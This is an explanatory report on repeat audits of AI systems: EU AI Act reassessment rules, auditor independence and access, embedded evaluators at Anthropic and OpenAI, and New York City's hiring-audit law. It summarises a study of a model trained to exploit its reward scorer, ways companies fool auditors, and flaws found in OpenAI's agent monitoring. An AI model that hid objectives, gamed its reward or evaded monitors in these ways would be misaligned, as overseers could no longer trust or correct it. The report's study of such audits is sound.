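
Any of these changes could affect who gets an interview. Whether the new language model counts as a substantial modification depends partly on whether the first assessment anticipated such an update. Providers can therefore reduce the number of later assessments by describing their plans broadly at the start. CERRE asks regulators for clearer criteria and for lists of examples that do and do not qualify. The criteria are ambiguous, although companies with an interest in predictable rules, including Microsoft, Apple and Booking.com, gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared.

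According to CERRE, EU guidance on product rules lets companies skip repeat tests on aspects that a modification left unchanged. Reusing earlier results makes frequent reassessment less work, provided somebody can show which aspects have not changed.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that wants to avoid the requirements therefore has a reason to leave an old system unchanged or to describe its changes as small. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

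Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can judge whether it still complies, but sets no interval for these checks. The original Act called for a detailed, binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced the template with guidance due by 2 September 2027. That deadline leaves providers of hiring tools three months to apply the guidance before their requirements start.

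### Agreeing on changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

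The AI Act has a similar exemption for systems that keep learning in use. Changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first conformity assessment. The provider can then release routine improvements quickly, and the regulator can examine the limits on these changes once instead of reviewing every update.

Such a plan works less well if several systems depend on one another. CERRE imagines a hospital where system A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses, and system C uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of A recalibrates it on newer patients, within an approved plan, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. But the makers of B and C tested their systems with the old estimates. If A now places some patients in a lower risk class,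 C, though itself unchanged, will wait for worse symptoms before alerting a nurse.

No single change in this example has to be substantial, so the conformity rules may not require anyone to reassess the combination. Article 72 partly addresses this by requiring providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems "where relevant". The hospital is best placed to notice the problem because only it sees all the systems together. Whenever one system is updated, the hospital could test the systems that use its output.

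### Reassessment rules at frontier developers

The companies that build the most advanced models publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and limit severe risks. The EU code of practice requires its signatories to have one. According to the law firm Kennedys, signatories commit to running lighter evaluations of the model at trigger points during its life. They also commit to reviewing the framework at least every 12 months after the model goes on the market, or sooner if they have reason to believe the framework is no longer adequate.

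Gilbert + Tobin, another law firm, puts these steps in order: lighter evaluations during early development, a full risk assessment before release, and monitoring afterwards. In the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories also recognise the importance of "continuously assessing" whether their safeguards work.

The evaluation organisation METR (2025) has written a sample framework for a hypothetical developer. The framework defines trigger points for lighter and full evaluations, during development and after release. It also includes an estimate of when the developer's models may reach higher tiers of risk. Such a forecast gives staff time to prepare the tests and safeguards for the next tier.

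These arrangements leave many decisions to the company, including what triggers a new audit. The trigger could be an increase in training computation, a new tool or a release to more users, and the choice determines what the company will miss. A trigger tied to public release, for example, would not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face incident. A framework also needs triggers for internal use and for changes to the safeguards.

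Outside enforcement is recent. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission could start demanding information, access to models or recalls on 2 August 2026 under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

### Should audits follow model changes?

Facchini argues that changes to a system should trigger a re-audit, and that providers should have to announce them. The providers' stated notice periods are all shorter than a year, so the results of an annual audit may be out of date before the next one. Facchini also wants every response to carry a version record with the model name the customer requested, the model that answered and a fingerprint of the technical set-up.

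The airline could store this record with each conversation. A program would compare new records with those from the last audit and rerun the stored tests if anything differed. If a passenger complained, staff could look up which version had answered and whether an auditor had examined it. An auditor could also state exactly which conversations a result covers.

Deployers would still need to test behaviour, because version records would not catch every change. Anthropic relaunched its Claude Fable 5 model on 1 July 2026 with the same trained parameters but a new safety filter, which could change which questions the model answers. A record of the model's name alone would not show this difference. Facchini also found that Anthropic is the only provider to promise without restriction that a fixed version will stay the same, and even that promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters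 and default settings.

Facchini also suggests auditing a provider's successive models together to see which properties persist, so that a deployer knows which faults to look for in the next model.

After a model change, the deployer can start by rerunning its stored tests, which may take a night, and call in auditors only if the results move beyond a set limit. This would reduce the cost, which is the most obvious objection to auditing after every change. Workshop participants told NIST that suppliers have little reason to build monitoring unless customers will pay for it.

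Automatic triggers can also overwhelm the staff who respond to them. Suppose the airline checks 20 measures every day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm. That gives about 73 false alarms a year. If each one triggered a week-long audit, they would take up more than one full-time auditor's time, and staff would soon start to ignore alarms. If a second check on fresh data had to confirm each alarm first, false alarms would trigger fewer than one audit a year. The second check would also dismiss some small but real changes, so the airline would still need its fixed-date audits.

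The hardest objection to answer is that a duty to re-audit after every model change would fall unfairly on deployers, who often cannot see the change. Workshop participants asked how to reduce the burden on customers. Facchini found no contract that guarantees a stable model or notice of a change, and a small company is unlikely to persuade a large provider to add such a guarantee.

The Omnibus helps somewhat. A company that builds a high-risk system on another company's model must have a written agreement with the supplier, covering the information, technical access and other assistance it needs to comply with the Act. Breaking this rule can now lead to a fine. The agreement could include notice of changes, but Facchini reads the Act as setting no minimum notice period, so the two companies still have to negotiate one.

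Facchini's division of responsibility is more workable. The provider would be responsible for the model and for whatever is served under its name, so it would have to announce changes and record versions. The deployer would be responsible for relying on an audit result that holds only for a specific date. If providers did not do their part, a strict duty to re-audit would mostly punish deployers for changes they could not reliably detect.

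## Who should audit, and what access and independence do they need?

The people with the most access to an AI system usually work for the company that built it, which gives them a reason to overlook its faults. Outside auditors have less reason to be lenient, but much less access.

### Four kinds of auditor

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes three conventional types of audit. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer checks, or hires someone to check, that a supplier has kept to the contract. In a third-party audit, a nominally independent organisation examines the company, usually against existing standards.

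These labels can hide who pays the auditor. Some writers call a consultant a third party even if the audited company chose and paid them. It is more useful to compare auditors by what they can see, how long they stay and whom they depend on.

| Auditor | Access | Continuity | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Usually the fullest: logs, code and colleagues | Can check every day | The employer controls pay, promotion and publication |
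| Hired auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Until the contract ends | The audited company chooses and pays the auditor |
| Regulator | Whatever the law allows | Depends on budget; often starts with a complaint | Little financial interest, but may rely on the company's data |
| Outside researchers, journalists and users | Mostly what any customer can see | Depends on grants and interest | No tie to the company, though a striking result may help them |

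A company can overrule its own staff. Raji and colleagues cite Google's dismissal of AI researchers after it blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. They also cite reports that Facebook suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Hired auditors face similar pressure if the company controls what they publish.

Public agencies have less to gain from a good result but may lack staff or measure the wrong thing. NIST regularly tested facial recognition software for years without comparing demographic groups. Gender Shades, an outside study, drew attention to the omission. Later tests found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times as likely as white men to be misidentified.

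Outside auditors can run into legal trouble. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) quotes an auditor who called the law probably the biggest barrier, because US computer crime legislation might cover automated data collection that breaks a website's terms. In 2020, a US court declined to treat such breaches by researchers as crimes, but the worry persisted.

The airline could use several of these auditors. Its own staff could check refund answers every day, and a hired auditor could regrade a sample each quarter. Passengers would still notice problems that neither had thought to look for.

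### What each kind of access shows

Farley and Lansang imagine an insurer that uses AI to set premiums. An auditor sends it test applications and finds that customers in some parts of town pay more. Once the insurer gives the auditor access to its systems, the auditor finds that this is because the data date from a time when many young drivers lived there and reported more accidents. The auditor can then recommend a fix and check it in later audits.

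The test applications needed only black-box access, which is the ability to send inputs and see outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors also need to examine the model's internals and the developer's records.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | That a fault exists, and how often it occurs in the test cases | Its cause, and faults that no test provoked |
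| Model internals | Read parameters and internal activity; retrain the model | Whether stronger attacks work, and whether safety training merely conceals a dangerous skill | Which model customers receive, and what the company knew |
| Staff and records | Interview employees; read logs, training records and earlier test results | How a fault arose, who knew, and whether anyone repaired it | Anything that nobody recorded or will discuss |

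Access to a model's internals makes attacks more efficient. An auditor with the parameters can calculate which change to a prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful answer and try that first, whereas an auditor with black-box access has to try one wording after another.

Companies worry that auditors might leak a model's parameters. Casper and colleagues answer that an auditor can work on the model without taking a copy away. For example, the company can run the auditor's programs on its own machines, or let the auditor work in a secure room.

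Auditors may need more than black-box access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only black-box access, failed. One team is a small sample, and because it lacked both the internals and the data, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

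Auditors need enough time to make use of their access. After the Hugging Face incident, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examined OpenAI's records. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site and eventually had six. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material, but their report described the agents' judgement as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

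### How a company can distort a repeated audit

A company can narrow the audit's scope. Raji and colleagues note that critics accused Twitter, Facebook and the hiring software company HireVue of concentrating on fairness while neglecting privacy, misinformation and whether the product worked. A company can also drop an unfavourable measure between audits to make the next report look better. Sometimes it can avoid the audit altogether, as employers in New York City can if they decide that the city's hiring law doesn't cover their tool.

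An AI developer that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Auditors have a reason to write favourable reports even if nobody asks them to, because they can see which of their competitors get hired again.

A company can mislead an auditor by choosing which data to supply. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women. It gives the auditor the files of 500 men and 500 women, choosing 250 approvals and 250 refusals from each group. Every file is genuine, but the auditor finds a 50% approval rate for both groups instead of 60% for men and 40% for women. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi et al., 2020) shows how to choose such a sample so that it still closely resembles the full data, which makes the fraud hard to detect.

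A company can treat an auditor's queries differently from everyone else's. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. An AI company might recognise an auditor's account, or questions from earlier rounds. Reusing questions makes rounds comparable but also makes the audit easier to recognise.

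In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) describe mathematically how a company could manipulate an audit. The company must stand by the answers it gave the auditor, but it may later switch to any model that would have given the same answers. An audit is manipulation-proof if all those models have nearly the same fairness score.

An auditor can learn how a simple system behaves by asking it a few questions. If a lender approves everyone above a cut-off on a scale of 1,000 scores, an auditor can find the cut-off with ten questions by halving the range each time, and then knows the decision for every score. A very flexible model can produce almost any combination of answers, so an auditor who has seen its decisions on 500 applicants still can't be certain about the 501st. *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (Godinot et al., 2024) proves that if a company's models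 can fit any data, no way of choosing questions beats random sampling for estimating properties such as the gap in approval rates between groups.

Random sampling still fails if the company recognises the auditor, so the auditor needs a second source of evidence. *On the Relevance of APIs Facing Fairwashed Audits* (Garcia Bourrée et al., 2023) proposes comparing what a platform's API returns to an auditor with what its ordinary pages show users. A company that alters only the API's answers will create a mismatch. The check works only if the auditor knows how closely the two sources should agree.

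Suppose the airline's assistant gets 1% of refund questions wrong when the auditor asks them from a known account. Passengers then donate 400 refund answers they received, of which 16 (4%) are wrong. If the true rate were 1%, a random sample of that size would contain 16 or more errors less than once in 100,000 times. But passengers with a grievance are more likely to donate, so this is a reason to investigate and not yet proof. The auditor could next send the same questions from the known account and from ordinary ones, in random order and without warning, so that the questions could not explain a consistent difference.

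Another defence is for the auditor to keep a private set of cases with known correct answers. Suppose the auditor sends the lender applications from 500 men and 500 women, and the lender would normally approve 300 of the men and 200 of the women. To hide the gap by making the rates equal, the lender has to change at least 100 answers. If those answers were right before, its accuracy falls by 10 percentage points, which the auditor may notice. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) works out when this method succeeds. It also shows that a public dataset is not enough, because the company can prepare answers to it that look both fair and accurate.

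### An experiment with pollution auditors

Technical defences don't help if the auditor doesn't want to find problems. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to choose and pay a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment, which they report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they changed four things:

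- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, which the researchers called back-checks
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the readings auditors reported were just below the limit.

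Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under the old and new systems at the same time and were more truthful only under the new one, so the improvement can't be explained by more honest people taking the job.

The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions followed a bell curve, the average plant under the new system would pollute less than about 58% of plants under the old one. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

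Because the four changes were mostly introduced together, the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Even a few back-checks could matter. If the regulator rechecks 10% of reports at random, an auditor who falsifies 20 reports has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of having at least one of them rechecked.

Auditors whom a company chooses and pays may report what the company wants, and changing who chooses and pays them can make them more truthful. This main lesson probably applies to AI. A second auditor could even do a similar back-check on the airline's refund answers by regrading a random sample of the same 400.

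Other parts of the experiment are harder to copy. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and an accepted way to measure it, but there is no comparable way to measure whether a model would work against its developer's safeguards. The regulator could also punish plants, whereas many AI audits are voluntary. Random assignment needs a large pool of qualified auditors, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI.

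### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise and spoke of "employee-like access". Such evaluators are usually called "embedded".

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner six days later. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the evaluators will watch models in training, follow release decisions and speak directly to employees. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

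Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group, under a partnership they announced in December 2025. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not appear to meet that standard.

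Anthropic also pays Accenture directly. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic says governments or a pooled fund should provide the money in the long term. A pooled fund would resemble Gujarat's central payments, although Anthropic would still choose the evaluator.

METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, so it did its work on the Hugging Face incident without a fee from OpenAI. But it has disclosed that it benefits from free use of companies' products and from access to unreleased models, which give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some of its own staff have close personal relationships with people at those companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably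 have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

METR and Redwood also tried embedded evaluation at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher each. They examined OpenAI's monitoring of its agents and found several weaknesses. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked these repairs.

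### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni, Korbak and Wang say that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak said the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, using access that she had once needed for work and had been unable to get removed.

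OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. It says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and not only in their dealings with an outside evaluator. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, adds that the company referred to a further breach of trust without saying what it was. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who are unsure what they may say will be less useful to an auditor. The three said their former colleagues had become more cautious.

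### The contracts so far

In mid-October, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes three levels of access that the company is developing to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Evaluators at the first level investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio has this level of access and is reviewing the part of a risk report that deals with chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators at the second level see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions,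 which they may dispute in public. The third level adds employee-like access, which METR has.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR and the AI research organisations Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show.

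| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring; staff whom OpenAI approves | Redactions; OpenAI must confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
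| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts | Redactions; no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce takes no payment, and its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, so readers can judge how much the limits on access affected its conclusions. But the report will not cover internal models, the kind responsible for most of the activity in the Hugging Face incident.

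METR's assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR can set its own priorities within that run, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Goodfire will study models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers debug and align them. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks more like contract work than an independent assessment, and the description supports him.

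Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that the company has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate.

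OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. These are reasonable points about a first trial, but the critics are right about the promise, because Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need some way to tell a six-week review from a deeper one. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper, proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which run from time-limited audits to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Miles Brundage founded after seven years at OpenAI.

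The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes a four-level scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models. Levels 2 and 3 involve more access and less reliance on the company's word, and Level 4 would be reliable enough for countries to base a treaty on. Such a scale would discourage a company from presenting a brief test as a full audit. A company could still earn a high level with a thorough audit that found serious faults.

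Brundage expects that insurers and large customers could demand audits even if the law does not require them. That might create a market for audits, but it leaves open who chooses the auditor.

### Would competing auditors lower their standards?

Freedman proposes that governments set safety standards in terms of outcomes and license private organisations to certify AI companies against them. Companies would join voluntarily and gain partial protection from some kinds of legal liability. Competition should then encourage the organisations to develop better tests.

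In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl expects auditors to compete on speed and cost. He compares them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and took their business elsewhere if an agency seemed too strict. The agencies gave their highest rating to packages that did not deserve it. Scholl fears that AI companies would choose whoever certified them fastest, and that some of the companies' customers would not mind, because other people would bear much of the harm.

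Under the proposal, the government sets the minimum standard and can withdraw the licence of an organisation that fails to ensure it is met. A related plan by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic would also let private regulators impose penalties on developers. Scholl doubts that the threat of losing a licence would be enough. The rating agencies also had government approval, but their penalties came about a decade later and never threatened their survival.

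Assigning auditors at random would remove the company's choice, but Scholl argues it would also remove the competition that was supposed to improve the tests. The Gujarat experiment suggests a possible solution. Its auditors could not compete for clients, but in the second year they could earn more by being accurate. A regulator could assign AI auditors at random and give more work to those whose reports withstood back-checks.

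This would suit refund errors or hiring decisions, which a second auditor can check within weeks. For rare disasters, a regulator might wait years to learn which auditors were right, and Scholl's objection is much harder to answer there. Farley and Lansang want the government to require audits and oversee the auditors directly, which would at least stop companies from opting out. The overseers would still have to judge auditors by their methods and effort, because there would be too few outcomes to judge them by.

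## Have legally required repeat audits been carried out?

Some legally required repeat audits have been carried out. The best-studied case is New York City's Local Law 144, which since July 2023 has required employers to have certain hiring tools audited every year and to post the results. Researchers found few audits in the first year and repeat audits in the second year for only about half of those, though the number the law required is unknown.

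Counting posted reports also mixes up whether an audit was done, whether the employer published it, and whether it was informative. An employer can pay for an audit and keep it private, or publish one with almost no information about its own hiring.

### What New York City requires

The law covers software that scores, ranks or selects people for hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it and takes complaints about employers that break it, according to its guidance *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

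An independent auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects or, if the tool gives scores instead, the share that scores above the median. The groups are the two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, so a full set has 23 rates. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest to get the impact ratios.

The employer must post a summary of the rates and ratios on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The summary may omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The law sets no minimum ratio, and an employer with a poor result can keep using the tool unchanged, though other discrimination laws still apply. Illinois instead prohibits the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, under amendments to its human rights law that took effect in January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

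In practice, employers decide for themselves whether Local Law 144 applies. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it, which means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only one would need an audit, because the other says its recruiters give the score less weight. Applicants have no formal way to challenge an employer's decision about whether the law applies.

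### A search of 391 employers

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as a job applicant would. The researchers listed companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, the 100 top-ranked internship providers, and companies from a small pilot study. They removed those with no presence near New York, which left 511 employers, and drew 391 at random. In October and November 2023, the students searched each employer's website and its profiles on two job sites for up to 30 minutes per employer.

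| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without such jobs at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The sample over-represents professional jobs. It may also overstate how common posted audits were, because the pilot searched specifically for them and found 14 from employers. If all 14 employers were on the list of 511, a random draw would have picked about 11 of them, more than half of the 18.

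The 5% is still not a compliance rate. An employer without a posted audit might be in any of these positions:

- it doesn't use such a tool
- it uses one but has never heard of the law
- it has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool
- it is still looking for an auditor
- it has an audit and has chosen not to post it
- it sends its notices to applicants by email or post
- it has posted the documents somewhere hard to find

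Only some of these break the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Galdón-Clavell cites their result as 5% of "covered employers", but nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

The researchers also had the organisation Consumer Reports email the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits that the searches had missed. The other said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, an effect of the law that a count of published audits would not show.

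### Audits that employers kept private

Several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues report this from interviews that Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) also used in *Auditing Work*, held with 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Wright and colleagues also found an employer that had taken its report down before their study began. An archived copy showed impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not reply to them, and it may simply have stopped using the tool.

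Employers have a legal reason to withhold a bad result. A low ratio on a public website could help a rejected applicant sue or prompt a federal investigation. The city's penalty for a violation is $500 to $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 for a full year. A discrimination case can cost much more, so lawyers may well advise employers that it is safer not to publish.

This probably makes the tools look better in published results than they are. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below that level. The auditors were giving impressions, not counts, but this gap would be expected if employers mostly published good results.

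Groves and colleagues' interviews also show why some audits are hard to carry out. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor that built the tool often holds the data. Vendors refused to share data they considered sensitive or proprietary, and non-disclosure agreements made sharing harder. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get what the audit needed.

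Even an auditor with access may find that the employer never recorded applicants' race or sex. The rules forbid guessing them, but interviewees said people do it anyway, often from names. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male.

The rules also leave room for selective use of data. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an audit may leave out particular periods of historical data if the published summary discloses this. Some employers also counted audits by another of their own departments as independent.

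Most interviewees nevertheless liked the aim of the law. Some said the law had led clients to document their AI systems for the first time and to involve more staff in decisions about them. Many interviewees sell audits or related advice, so they gain from a law that creates demand for both.

### The state checks the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on how well the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

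RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, whereas the department had found one among the same companies. One company may account for several instances, and the breaches are only potential because the auditors also had to judge which tools the law covers. Even so, the difference suggests that the department was missing cases it could have investigated.

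Part of the reason is that enforcement relied on complaints. Applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain about it. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published in 2024. The Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Those employers were therefore harder to catch than ones that posted a flawed audit.

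People who wanted to complain also faced problems. State auditors tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's general helpline, and DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes what they found.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and DCI Consulting reports that the department agreed to adopt most of them. DCI therefore expects stricter enforcement, but it sells these audits and would benefit if employers expected it too. Separately, City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Neither the department's promises nor the study shows that the department now catches more breaches.

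### The second year

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest collection of these audits. The researchers searched for more than a year and found 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The reports contained 116 audits, each of one tool for one type of job. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has filed complaints about discriminatory hiring software, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the results.

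Of the 25 reports found from 2023, 13 had a follow-up report in 2024. Only five of those 13 cover a named employer's use of a tool: Burlington, Citizens, JetBlue, Morgan Stanley and the law firm Sheppard Mullin. The other eight cover vendors' products in general. The law does not require vendors to have audits, but their reports may help sell the product or help customers comply.

The remaining 12 have no successor in the collection. The employer may have skipped the next audit, done it privately, stopped using the tool, or posted the new report where the researchers didn't find it. The collection ends before most third annual audits were due, so it doesn't show whether employers continued the audits.

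Almost all the 2024 reports used the same auditor and type of data as the 2023 reports, which helps with comparison, but some also appeared to use data from the same period. Such an audit can meet an annual deadline without examining anything the tool did since the last one. Others used newer data but sometimes combined it with the old, so the average would partly hide a change in the latest year.

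The figures changed in some cases, but it was hard to say why. The reports generally lacked a version number or any other sign of whether the vendor had altered the tool. A lower ratio might come from new software, different applicants or a different choice of data, so Gerchick and colleagues do not claim that the tools became more or less fair.

Employers and auditors also made comparison harder by overwriting old reports with new ones at the same web address. The researchers began saving permanent copies but still had to drop one report that disappeared from its website before they had archived it. The city keeps no public collection of the reports. If it required employers to file every report with the department, anyone could see which employers had stopped reporting, and no employer could replace an unfavorable report unnoticed.

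### How informative are the published audits?

Gerchick and colleagues classified the data as historical, meaning records of real applicants, in 75% of audit reports and as test data in 16%. They could not tell in the other 9%. The city allows test data when there is too little historical data for a statistically meaningful result. One audit used a random-number function to generate applicants' scores, and another used test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate, so neither can show how the tool treats real people.

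The historical data in an employer's report may come from other employers, because auditors can pool records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer relying on a pooled audit is supposed to have contributed its own data, but readers usually can't tell how much. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports of audits by DCI Consulting on tools from the vendor HireVue. Some results in these reports were identical, probably because they came from the same analysis. Pooling is legal and gives auditors more data on small groups, but it also averages results across employers that use the tool very differently.

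An audit can follow the city's rules by comparing the shares of men and women who score above the median, and still miss a gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. If the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 70 of them are men, then 7% of men and 3% of women get an interview, and the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

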